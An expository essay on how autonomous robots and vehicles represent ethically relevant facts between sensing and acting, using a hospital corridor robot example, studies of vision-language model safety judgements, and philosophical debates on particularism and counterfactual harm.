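# Representing ethical principles between perception and action in autonomous systems

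## The layer between sensing and acting

Autonomous robots and self-driving cars take in measurements such as pixel values from cameras, distances from laser scanners and speeds from radar. Ethical principles concern things like people, harm, consent and intention. To follow them, a system needs a way to derive the relevant facts from its measurements. Its *moral feature layer*, or "the layer", is the representation of those facts that it computes from sensor data. Each entry in the layer is a *moral feature*, such as "a person is in the water" or "expected harm to the cyclist is 0.2". A *principle* is a rule or a weighing that takes moral features as input and permits, requires or ranks actions.

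This subject is part of machine ethics, the field that studies how to build machines that act ethically. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 such machines and includes only systems that respond explicitly to ethical variables. This excludes an aeroplane autopilot, which protects its passengers because its designers built it carefully, but has no representation of harm or of a person in its software.

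### What one clause of Asimov's law requires

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, written for fiction, begins "A robot may not injure a human being". In *Deciding Machines*, Greenberg (2020) treats this clause as a practical starting point and identifies three questions it raises: what counts as a human being, how a human can be injured, and which things can cause the injury. A robot has to answer all three from its sensor data before it can obey the clause.

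Finding humans in an image, knowing how they come to harm, and recognising what could injure them are not equally hard. The first is a matter of recognising a category, and the second is general knowledge about bodies and minds. The third depends on the relation between an object and a person. A full kettle is harmless on a high shelf and dangerous within a toddler's reach, but the label "kettle" is correct in both cases. Greenberg objected that the labels computers put on images did not capture such relations. Greenberg's remedy, called moral-scene assessment, is to identify the beings in a scene that can suffer, then the objects that endanger or help them, and only then to reason about possible harms.

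Asimov's law goes on to forbid letting a human come to harm through inaction. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, a paper on healthcare robots that Greenberg co-wrote, object that this runs together two principles that medical ethics keeps apart, not harming and giving aid. The difference matters for the layer. To avoid causing harm, a robot mostly needs facts about its own movements and what they might hit. To give aid, it needs facts about people it has never touched, and its designers have to decide how far its responsibility for them extends. (What counts as harm in the first place is a further dispute, with several rival theories.)

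Designers cannot reserve the layer for rare emergencies. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz argues that any everyday decision can become a morally charged one, in which every option, including doing nothing, might hurt somebody.

### The chain, and what it rules out

Write x for the sensor data, including whatever recent history the system keeps. A *feature extractor* f, usually a neural network, turns x into the layer z. A decision rule π, which contains the principles, turns z into an action a:

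z = f(x), a = π(z).

Now suppose two scenes give different sensor data, x₁ and x₂, but the same features, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂) = z. Then

π(f(x₁)) = π(z) = π(f(x₂)),

and the system does the same thing in both scenes. If π chooses partly at random, the probabilities are the same in both.

Whether π is a cost-benefit sum, a list of duties or a network trained on a million human judgements, it gives the same answer for two scenes if f has removed the difference between them, and a more sophisticated π cannot recover that difference. Suppose the right action is to stop in a fraction p of the scenes that produce a given z, and to drive on in the rest. A rule that stops with probability q errs with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This expression is linear in q, so its minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1, and no rule that uses only z can err less often than the smaller of p and 1 − p.

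The choice of features therefore limits which ethics the system can follow. If no entry in z varies with consent, the system cannot treat a willing person differently from an unwilling one, whatever its principles on consent. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue informally that whoever selects the features a system attends to has, "to some extent", already picked a moral theory. Their example is a system configured to look at an action's consequences but not the agent's motives. The qualification is needed because a list of features excludes theories that depend on other facts but seldom leaves only one.

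The argument also applies one step earlier, between the world and the sensors. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* gives a near-instance.

That 2026 study gave a language model thermal video of only 32 by 24 pixels and asked whether someone had fallen. The model recognised none of 24 falls from a bed, because at that resolution a person on the bed and a person on the floor beside it differ by a few rows of pixels. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, made the general point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "the AI can only make sense of what it sees".

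Even when a system's features separate two scenes, it can still make the wrong decision. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, on 60 pairs of images. The models correctly answered a question about what was visible for 48 to 51 pairs, but correctly judged safety for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had perceived the relevant detail, so the error arose after perception, on the π side of the chain.

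### A person on the corridor floor

A hospital robot delivering medicines at night might turn a corner and find a person lying on the floor, who may be injured, resting or exercising. The robot has a camera, a laser scanner, a microphone, a loudspeaker and a map of the building. Its instructions include a simple principle of aid: if someone nearby urgently needs help and nobody is giving it, stop and call staff.

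The scanner detects a low shape about as long as an adult, four metres ahead. A standard detector can add "person", "lying" and perhaps "eyes closed" from the camera image. The principle depends on a fact that is not among these outputs.

| Fact the duty depends on | Sensor evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The person needs help | A horizontal body, still for eight seconds | Sleep, a held stretch and unconsciousness can all look like this |
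| The need is urgent | Skin colour, breathing movements, visible blood | Dim light, clothing or the person's position can hide them |
| Nobody is helping already | No one else in view | A colleague may have gone for a doctor |
| The person would accept help | Speech, if there is any | Silence settles nothing |

If the layer contains only "person, lying, still", the three cases share one z and the robot must treat them alike. Richer features help tell them apart. *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017) describes a robot that examined a fallen person along the lines of first-aid guidelines, checking the position of the chin for the airway, pose and wounds for bleeding, and bluish skin for circulation. Knowing how the person came to be lying there would also help. The model in the thermal-video study raised no false alarm in 315 clips of people lying down on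 the floor and getting up again, but those clips included the movement, whereas the delivery robot arrives when the person is already down.

A robot can also ask the person a question. Speaking changes what it senses next, so it can distinguish scenes that looked the same a moment earlier. Someone doing stretches, for example, will answer. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged care robot for older adults that uses this approach. If the robot detects signs that a person is lying down or has closed eyes, it starts a 60-second spoken check and enters emergency mode if it gets no answer. Its designers note that a sleeping person may not hear the question. The check can therefore identify someone who is exercising, but it can't reliably distinguish sleep from unconsciousness, which is the most important distinction. The designers suggest adding context, such as the time of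 day or whether the person is on a bed or sofa. Finding the person on a corridor floor at night would be informative but not conclusive.

If leaving an injured person is 50 times as bad as disturbing a healthy one, a robot that is unsure whether someone is injured should stop whenever the chance of injury exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A high rate of false alarms can therefore be a reasonable choice, but staff who answer many needless calls come to ignore them.

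Vision-language models are more likely to mistake safe scenes for emergencies than to miss real ones. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested 17 models on images of emergencies paired with similar-looking safe scenes, such as a person receiving resuscitation and a class practising it on a mannequin. The models classified between 31% and 96% of the safe scenes as dangerous and missed between 2% and 30% of the emergencies. Prompting four of the models to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk reduced false alarms but made them miss more emergencies. In most errors, the models identified the objects correctly but misinterpreted what they meant in context.

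Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern persists in *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated household with six real alarms and eight benign or faulty ones. A model listed as Astra intervened in all fourteen cases. Gemma 4 31B intervened in only one of the eight benign or faulty cases, but also in only four of the six real ones. Astra passed a separate pair of tasks in which a resident's watch reported a fall, correctly in one and falsely in the other. A camera could tell those two cases apart because the false alert came from someone standing up, but in the corridor everyone is lying down.

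### Three places to put the layer

The chain above makes the layer the *sole input* to the decision. This gives the strongest form of control, because any difference in behaviour between two scenes must come from a difference in z, and an engineer can find the entry responsible. The drawback, which follows from the indistinguishability argument, is that later stages cannot recover a feature missing from z or correct f when it wrongly outputs "no person".

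The layer can instead feed an *action filter*, a component that checks proposed actions against principles. A planner ρ sees the full sensor data x and proposes an action b = ρ(x). The filter g reads z and either allows b or replaces it, so that a = g(z, b). Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots is a well-known example. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar filter in daily commercial use, a separate onboard system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. These safety and legal rules are narrower than ethical principles, and Waymo's checker is partly a learned system.

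A filter leaves the planner free to use details that nobody listed. The filter's own verdicts are still limited by z, since the same proposal with the same z gets the same verdict. A filter also suits prohibitions better than duties. In the corridor, a planner may propose a detour around the body at a safe distance. This path hits nobody and breaks no traffic rule, so a filter built to catch collisions will approve it. To enforce the duty of aid, the filter must be able to reject a plan to carry on, and it needs a sensible replacement, because an emergency stop in the middle of the corridor could block the resuscitation team.

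Finally, the layer can be a *side channel* to an end-to-end system, which is trained to go from sensor data to action with no designed layer in between. The action is then a = ρ(x), and engineers use z for monitoring or as a training signal. The system loses no information when it decides, and engineers still get a readable account of the scene to test against, but the action need not depend on z.

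Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, found a gap of this kind in three end-to-end robot models. They showed the models about 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm, for instance by dropping a mug or starting a kitchen fire, and measured how far each model's internal state departed from its pattern in calm scenes. The departure peaked as the harm became visible, and was clearer in the parts that process images and language than in the part that generates movement. In five of the six combinations of model and video collection, the first predicted movement went mostly towards the danger. However, much of the internal reaction tracked motion and changes on the screen, and the study did not compare movements in calm scenes, so the movement towards danger may just be ordinary task behaviour. The models also had no designed layer between sensing and acting. The study supports only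 the conclusion that a signal can be present inside a network and have little influence on what the robot does.

### Whether to have a designed layer at all

Designers who want this layer give three main reasons. First, they can inspect it. If a robot drives past an injured visitor, they can check the log to see whether it failed to recognize a person in need or recognized one and decided badly. Second, they can correct one part without retraining the rest. Third, they can reuse principles, so a hospital can give the same rule about helping people to a delivery robot and a cleaning robot, provided both supply the features the rule needs. All three benefits depend on the layer's features representing what they are named for. A system can reach correct decisions even when they don't, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

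Some evidence suggests that explicit structure also improves performance. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on laboratory hazards. The models did well when given a scene graph, a written list of objects and their relations, and much worse when given only the image. Training models to write the scene graph before predicting hazards nearly doubled their score on synthetic images and roughly tripled it on a small set of real ones. Because the models learned to produce this structure themselves, the result supports having an intermediate description more than it supports a list fixed by hand.

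The case for end-to-end learning starts with the information lost when perception is reduced to a list of labelled objects. A planner that receives only "person, lying" gets no information about the yoga mat, the hospital gown or the detector's uncertainty. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, also argues that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, and that a network trained on human driving learns to weigh them as humans do. Intentions, such as whether an animal at the roadside means to cross, are also hard to write as code. The argument is persuasive for puddles but less so for giving aid, because people don't always do what they think they ought to do, and a robot trained on records of people walking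 past someone on the floor would learn to do the same.

Both companies have something to sell, and as Axios observes, the standards Waymo recommends also favour its own head start. Their designs differ less than their argument suggests. Waymo has abandoned its early collection of specialised detectors and now prefers to learn what is relevant from data rather than rely on "brittle human priors". According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learned numerical codes carry information between the parts of its model, and training signals pass through the whole model, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements, which Waymo uses to validate trajectories on the road, run simulations and score behaviour during training. This explicit layer is both a filter input and a side channel, and is never the planner's only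 input.

Charisi and colleagues doubt that any learning system can be neutral between ethical theories, because someone must still configure it to attend to some aspects of its data and ignore others. An end-to-end system has no list of relevant features, so that choice lies in its sensors, how its training examples are selected and how success is defined, where it is harder to read than an entry named "person in need of help".

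## Whether morality can be captured by a list of features

Anyone who fixes the entries of a moral feature layer in advance assumes that a finite list of facts can settle what is right. Moral philosophers have long argued about this assumption, though mostly not in relation to machines. *Generalists* think morality is best understood through principles, and *particularists* deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces the particularist side back to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part.

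### What supervenience guarantees

Almost everyone in this debate accepts *supervenience*, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If it was wrong for one nurse to read a patient's diary but not for another, the two cases must differ in some other way. Perhaps the second patient asked the nurse to read it.

Write D(w) for the complete non-moral description of a situation w, and M(w) for the correct moral verdict on it. Supervenience then states that

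if D(w₁) = D(w₂), then M(w₁) = M(w₂),

so there is a function g such that M(w) = g(D(w)). Some description always suffices, namely the complete one.

Supervenience does not imply that g is short or usable. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe every situation, there are 1,048,576 possible descriptions, and g could be a table with a separate verdict for each. Fewer than one in a thousand such tables has a description even eleven bits shorter than the table itself, because there are fewer short descriptions than tables. Morality may be far more orderly than a random table, but supervenience alone gives no reason to expect that.

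Some generalists have nevertheless used supervenience to argue for exceptionless principles, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* lists this among the popular arguments against particularism. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that a function like g isn't a principle. It mixes relevant facts with irrelevant ones, combines an enormous number of alternatives and explains nothing.

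The guarantee of supervenience also covers the whole state of the world, including old promises and private intentions that do not appear in a camera image. Two scenes can therefore produce the same entries in the layer and still require different actions without violating supervenience.

### Which properties matter, and how

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give a precise account of what a usable description would have to contain. They show that a very large class of moral theories can take the same two-part form. A choice context K offers a set of available options. The first part of a theory is a function N that picks out the properties that matter in K. Write N(a, K) for those that option a has. The second part is a weighing relation ≽ over bundles of properties, where S ≽ T means that bundle S outweighs bundle T or ties with it. The permissible options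 are then

R(K) = {a : N(a, K) ≽ N(b, K) for every available option b}.

For a utilitarian, N picks out facts about total welfare and ≽ ranks more welfare above less. In a robot, N corresponds to the choice of entries in the layer, and ≽ is part of the decision rule.

Some of the properties that matter depend on which other options are available. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which it is impolite for a guest to take the largest slice of cake. If there is a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the large slice is gone, only the small one is polite. No fixed ranking of slices fits both cases, because medium and small must tie in the first and small must rank higher in the second. Adding the property "largest on offer" solves the problem, but computing it requires comparing each slice with the others.

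Two moral theories can also reach the same verdicts using different properties. For example, a rescue boat might be able to reach only one of two flooded houses, with eight people at risk in total. One theory ranks the options by how many people the crew saves, and a rival theory by how many die.

| Option | Brought out alive | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the north house | 3 | 5 |
| Go to the south house | 5 | 3 |
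| Take four volunteers into the flood | 7 | 5 |

If only the two houses are available, survivors always equal eight minus deaths, so both theories imply that the boat should go south. The theories agree whenever the number of people at risk is the same whatever the crew does, so decisions made in those contexts cannot show which theory the crew followed. Taking the volunteers raises the number at risk to twelve. The first theory then implies that the crew should take them, while the second still implies that the boat should go south.

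In this example, the agreement ends when the range of choices widens. Dietrich and List point out that two theories can also agree on every verdict and still differ about what makes actions right, much as rival scientific theories can fit all the same observations. A designer therefore cannot determine from a set of correct decisions alone, however large, which features belong in the layer.

Knowing that a theory *can* take this two-part form doesn't help either. If any property is admissible, including "being option a in context K", then every conceivable pattern of verdicts can take that form, and the result is the giant table again. Dietrich and List conclude that one must first decide, at least provisionally, which properties might matter. That is an ethical decision, which the formal theory doesn't settle.

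### Facts that change sides

The simplest feature list would give each feature a fixed weight and add up the weights. Dietrich and List classify such a theory as *atomistic*, meaning that adding the same further properties to two bundles of properties never changes which bundle ranks higher. A theory is *holistic* if such an addition can change the ranking.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy defends a particularism based on holism, the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. He starts with a case outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even an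 outweighed one. Dancy thinks moral reasons behave similarly. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour when the act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping a torturer's brow while he works is considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

Dancy also separates facts that favour an action from facts that enable other facts to favour it. For example, a promise favours doing what one promised. The absence of duress enables the promise to favour this, but is not itself a reason to act.

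Suppose a promise supplies a reason of strength 1 if it was made freely and none if it was extracted by force. Let p = 1 if an option keeps the promise and d = 1 if the promise was forced, with each 0 otherwise. If we score options by adding fixed weights, p must have a weight of 1 to score the free promise correctly. The weight of d must be 0, because a forced promise supplies no reason to break it. Keeping a forced promise then scores 1 + 0 = 1, although it should score 0. The rule p(1 − d) gets all the cases right. Holism therefore rules out a fixed weight for each feature, but it allows a fixed list if the list includes facts such as d, which affect whether other features supply reasons, and a suitable principle combines them.

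A fixed list of features would fail if moral principles had endless exceptions, and Dancy suspects that they do. A generalist can amend the principle on promises to exclude promises to do something immoral, then forced promises, and so on, with "no obvious stopping point". One of Dancy's stranger cases is a promise not to keep one's next three promises. If he is right, every fixed list will eventually give the same entries to two situations that call for different actions, and a system that relies on the list must get at least one of them wrong.

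Dietrich and List note that redefining the properties can make a holistic theory atomistic again, for instance by treating "keeps a freely made promise" as a single property. Against this sort of move, Dancy argues that the combined property guarantees that a reason is present without being one itself. This distinction matters to anyone who wants the system to give its true reasons, though it doesn't affect which action the system picks.

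### Concepts that outsiders may not be able to follow

John McDowell, whose work influenced later particularists, argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, "a sort of perceptual capacity". Being alert to other people's feelings isn't enough. Sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right, even though respecting it will upset somebody else, and a person who misses this will act wrongly out of gentleness. McDowell infers that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others. A designer who accepted this argument could not build a kindness detector from signs of distress alone.

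McDowell also doubts that virtuous people weigh reasons at all. When courage requires facing a danger, a brave person sees the risk as "silenced", meaning that it gives them no reason to run in that situation, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A system that scored the risk and gave other considerations a higher score might still act correctly, but its scores would misdescribe how the brave person sees the situation. He finds it implausible that rules could capture any adult moral outlook, because however subtle the code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would strike its own author as wrong.

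A later argument of McDowell's concerns what philosophers now call *thick concepts*, such as "cruel", "honest" and "courageous", which both describe and evaluate. ("Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they carry little description.) McDowell argues that not every thick concept can be split into a plain description and an attitude, as "cruel" might be split into causing pain for amusement and disapproval. Blomberg (2007) reconstructs his case in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*. If the split always worked, an outsider could learn which acts a community calls by such a word, and predict its use in new cases, without trying to understand why the community cares. McDowell finds it implausible that an outsider could do this for every thick concept.

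If McDowell is right, cruel acts may be *shapeless* at the non-moral level, meaning that no non-evaluative similarity picks out all and only those acts. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare this to the case of tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but the class of tin openers plays no role in physics because physics does not include the concept of purpose. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts cannot be split must accept shapelessness, and with it a radical holism and particularism.

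If moral concepts are shapeless, no formula over features such as force, posture and facial expression will identify "cruel" correctly in every new case. Designers could still add "cruel" as a separate feature, but they would have to base it on the judgements of people who share the relevant outlook, with no definition to check it against. On the strictest reading, even this would eventually fail, because a system that only imitates those judgements would, like an outsider, not share the outlook behind them.

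R. M. Hare, one of McDowell's main targets, replied that a person who places no value on kindness can still predict whom others will call kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a descriptive sense to extrapolate from, which is the point in dispute. But Blomberg still judges McDowell's argument weak, partly because it rests on a contestable intuition about what the outsider could learn. That judgment seems right. How well an outsider can predict a community's use of a word is an empirical question, and imperfect prediction may still be good enough for many purposes.

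### Whether there is a pattern, and whether anyone can write it down

In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed a compromise. He held that certain features always count the same way, other things being equal, but he saw no use in exceptionless principles for deciding which prevails when they conflict. Keeping a promise, showing gratitude, acting justly and not causing harm each count in favour of an action, and Ross called these *prima facie* duties. Other reasons apply only in some situations because they derive from these duties. In Dancy's example, a son expects his father in London, which gives the father a reason to travel if he has promised to and perhaps none otherwise.

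Ross's view would suit a fixed list well, since the list would be short and each feature would always count in the same direction, for or against an act. Ross leaves the weighing to human judgement, so a machine needs a substitute, and some systems have assigned numbers to the duties. Dancy's cases challenge the claim that the direction never changes, but less than they seem to, because a follower of Ross can insist that a forced promise still has a little weight, which something else always outweighs. The follower and Dancy would then reach the same verdicts and disagree only about the explanation.

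Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, a chapter first published in 2000. They point out that moral judgement closely follows descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong, learn that breaking it saved a life and change our minds, then learn that many more people died as a result and change them back. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument in detail. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the examples share something learners pick up on, even if it is a long and complicated "this or that or the other". They argue that if right actions had nothing in common at the natural level, our consistent use of the word "right" would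 be incredible.

Tsu collects several replies. If the common element is so complex, it is unclear how anyone learns it, and nobody has managed to state it even for "game". Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people sort things by comparing them with typical examples, since they take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. People may also reason with default rules that allow exceptions. Another reply, in the spirit of McDowell, is that what unites the cases may come from us. A Chinese observer may see filial piety when a grown-up child dances in bright costume before aged parents, while a foreigner who has watched the same performance several times may still not see why the word applies.

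These replies weaken the claim that all right acts share a property, but they do less damage to the claim that there is some kind of pattern. Comparing a case with typical examples is a way to classify it from its facts, and so is applying a set of defaults with exceptions. If the unity comes from shared human responses, those responses are natural facts too, and a description that includes them may restore the pattern. Finite brains that reliably sort new cases must do so by some finite means.

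A finite set of examples never determines which pattern a learner has picked up. McDowell illustrates this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who seems to have learned to add 2, and whose answers fit that rule up to 1000, but who then writes 1004 and 1008. Similarly, a moral classifier that has matched human judgement on every case so far could depart from it on new cases.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism but deny that it helps the particularist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a principle may be able to capture how reasons, and the conditions that enable or defeat them, behave, as p(1 − d) does for promises. They cite Immanuel Kant as a precedent, since for him someone's happiness arguably counts in favour of an action when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. Dancy responds that holism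 would make any such principle a "cosmic accident". But in McKeever and Ridge's example, if goodness simply were non-malicious pleasure, the principle would be no accident, even though pleasure would count in some cases and not in others. *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010) goes further and tries to explain holism itself from a few simple assumptions.

McKeever and Ridge also argue that a wise person can judge a full range of new situations reliably only if the number of possible reasons, enablers and defeaters is finite and these interact in regular ways. Critics answer that this overstates the reliability of practical wisdom, which might fail in utterly novel circumstances. The objection is fair, but it does little to support the view that morality is open-ended, because the critics concede that human competence may not extend beyond cases where the regularities hold.

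Holism is therefore still compatible with principles, and the claim that no pattern exists is hard to defend, at least for cases that people judge reliably. It is much easier to defend the claim that nobody can write the pattern down, because none of the generalist arguments produces the pattern, limits its length or shows that anyone could state it without words like "cruel". A fixed list could still be adequate for a restricted setting, such as a hospital corridor, where the exceptions that matter may be few enough to find.

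A list of features does not easily capture the phrase "other things being equal". Richard Holton suggests reading "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little add that in some settings, such as a game in which bluffing is part of the fun, the rule against lying loses its point. A system can confirm "that's it" only for the facts on its list. If the list omits games, the system may be unable to distinguish a bluff at cards from a lie to a patient.

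### Noticing what matters

People cannot apply a moral principle to facts they overlook. The philosopher Lawrence Blum describes two subway passengers, one distinctly aware that a woman nearby is uncomfortable and the other paying her no particular attention. They might still agree on every principle about helping strangers. Martha Nussbaum, whom Tsu counts among those who deny that morality can be codified, likewise treats close attention to the particulars of a situation as part of moral ability.

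Jonna Vance and Preston Werner have turned this idea into a psychological hypothesis, which *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023) sets out and criticises. They propose that human perceptual attention tends to go to non-moral properties that are morally relevant, such as someone wincing in pain. This would explain why good people notice what others miss, and how they pick out part of a busy scene as a situation that calls for moral judgement. It may also explain why they misread suffering less often, since people in laboratory experiments report what appears on a screen more accurately when a cue has drawn their attention to the right spot.

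Others think that people can perceive wrongness itself. Robert Audi has defended such a view without becoming a particularist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* discusses the thesis that sense experience directly justifies some moral beliefs, as seeing a cat justifies believing that a cat is there. Critics object that wrongness cannot cause anything and so cannot cause an experience. Defenders reply that wrongness supervenes on things that can cause experiences, such as a blow, which makes the link between what one sees and what is wrong reliable enough. Critics also object that wrongness has no particular look, and that people form justified moral beliefs about imagined cases, where there is nothing to see. The 2023 critique adds that nobody has found empirical evidence of perceptual experiences with moral content.

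The attentional account avoids these difficulties but explains less. Much of what matters morally cannot be seen, such as the history that turns an innocent-sounding remark into a racist signal. Someone who attends perfectly to all the non-moral facts also still needs a way to draw a moral conclusion from them. The critique gives the example of Leo Tolstoy, who believed that progress could justify executions until he watched one in Paris. He already knew that a guillotine separates the head from the body, so closer attention to familiar facts can hardly explain why seeing it happen led him to abandon the theory. The critique attributes such changes to emotion, which can respond to memory and background knowledge as well as to what is in view.

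Sarah McGrath argues that judgements about particular cases are among our most basic moral evidence. Someone sees a father hug his child, judges it good, and only afterwards generalises. This suggests that noticing comes before principles, but a principle may still be at work when someone feels they simply see the answer. McKeever and Ridge observe that a fluent speaker can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if rules govern grammar. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, finds that the perceptual metaphor is also a problem for particularists, because it can lead them to treat moral facts as simply given to an observer.

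What people notice probably depends on their principles and can also change them. Attention is selective, so a habit of attending to distress already reflects a view that distress matters, even if the person could not state it. But the execution could not have overturned Tolstoy's principles if they had fully controlled what he took to be relevant. A layer with a fixed list of features allows only the first kind of noticing. New observations change the values of the features, but someone outside the system has to decide that a feature is missing.

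## Representing people, harms, causes and intentions

A delivery robot that encounters a person on the floor of a hospital corridor needs several different kinds of facts about them. It can estimate some, such as the body's position and posture, fairly directly from sensor data. Whether driving past would harm the person is harder to establish, because the answer depends partly on what would happen if the robot acted differently. The person's intentions, promises and refusals may not appear in the data at all.

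### People and the things that can hurt them

A principle against harm protects only beings that can be harmed, so a record of the corridor starts with who is there. Greenberg calls this step mind perception. In practice, systems usually use a person detector instead, which can wrongly include a resuscitation mannequin because it looks like a person and miss a guide dog that can suffer.

The robot then has to connect each being to whatever could hurt it. Hutler and colleagues describe a *harm ontology*, a catalogue of the ways people come to harm, which one of them is building as a network of linked facts. Computer vision identifies objects and their attributes, as well as individual people and their vulnerabilities, and the network links both to the same set of possible hazards. The robot can then infer that an object is dangerous to a particular person from the object's attributes and that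 person's vulnerabilities. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe causes a moment's inconvenience, but a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly shopper's walker may cause a serious injury.

Their catalogue also covers financial loss, emotional distress, damage to dignity or reputation, and damage to things a culture values. A robot can cause these harms without touching anyone. For instance, elderly patients can become as attached to a robotic pet as to a real animal, so the robot's behaviour can distress them.

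Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, propose a way to fill such a catalogue. They start from "thick harm verbs", such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". Like the thick concepts McDowell discussed, each verb both conveys a mechanism and marks the result as bad. A human analyst, assisted by a large language model, works out what the verb implies about the objects involved, their properties, the mechanism and the conditions in which it does damage. These implications are then used to specify what a robot has to track. An analysis along these lines might give the following for the corridor.

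| | Crush | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The robot's wheel and a hand on the floor | A tablet from the robot's tray and the person's body |
| Properties | The robot's weight, the softness of a hand | The drug and dose, the person's allergies and other medicines |
| Mechanism | Pressure between wheel and floor | Absorption after swallowing |
| Conditions | The hand lies in the wheel's path while the robot moves | The tray is open and within reach of someone confused |

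The robot's sensors and general knowledge supply nearly everything in the "crush" column, but most of the "poison" column has to come from a medical record or a guess about the person's state of mind. Designers can therefore use the method early on to identify which harms a given robot could recognise. Each entry still needs a detector, which analysing the verb does not provide. McDowell's doubts about splitting thick concepts are a minor problem for "crush", which has a clear physical description, but a more serious one for "humiliate", because whether a remark humiliates someone depends on how the people present understand it.

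*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) starts from ethical theories instead of verbs. It lists more than 66 types of harm to humans and non-humans in eleven categories, and aligns the categories with eleven ethical theories. It also gives harms attributes such as duration and reversibility, which affect how serious a harm is. For a robot, these attributes may matter more than the length of the list, because a bruise and a severed finger are both physical injuries, and a principle that treats them the same will guide the robot poorly.

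The corridor record can now begin:

- **Being:** one adult, with probability 0.97
- **Body:** lying on one side, still for eight seconds
- **Exposure:** left hand 30 centimetres inside the robot's planned path
- **Hazard:** a wheel could crush the hand, with lasting damage
- **Susceptibility:** unknown until someone identifies the person

### Harm as a comparison with what did not happen

A list of injuries is not enough to determine whether an event counts as harm. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* observes that medical ethicists often apply the principle of doing no harm without defining "harm". Hutler and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a surgical robot, which must treat a planned incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as harm, although both are cuts in living tissue.

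Philosophers most often define harm by comparison. An action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a quantity. Let U(a) be how well off a person is after action a, and U(ā) how well off the same person would have been after a default action ā, such as giving a placebo. The expected harm and benefit of a are the averages

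h(a) = E[max{0, U(ā) − U(a)}], b(a) = E[max{0, U(a) − U(ā)}].

The maximum keeps gains and losses apart, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Subtracting the first average from the second gives

b(a) − h(a) = E[U(a)] − E[U(ā)].

A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between two actions if one has more harm and exactly as much more benefit.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

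| | Survival | Benefit over no treatment | Harm compared with no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, because the patients it fails to cure fare as they would have without it. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, and if it does so regardless of whether they would have survived the disease, half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. A system that compares only survival rates would have no reason to prefer it.

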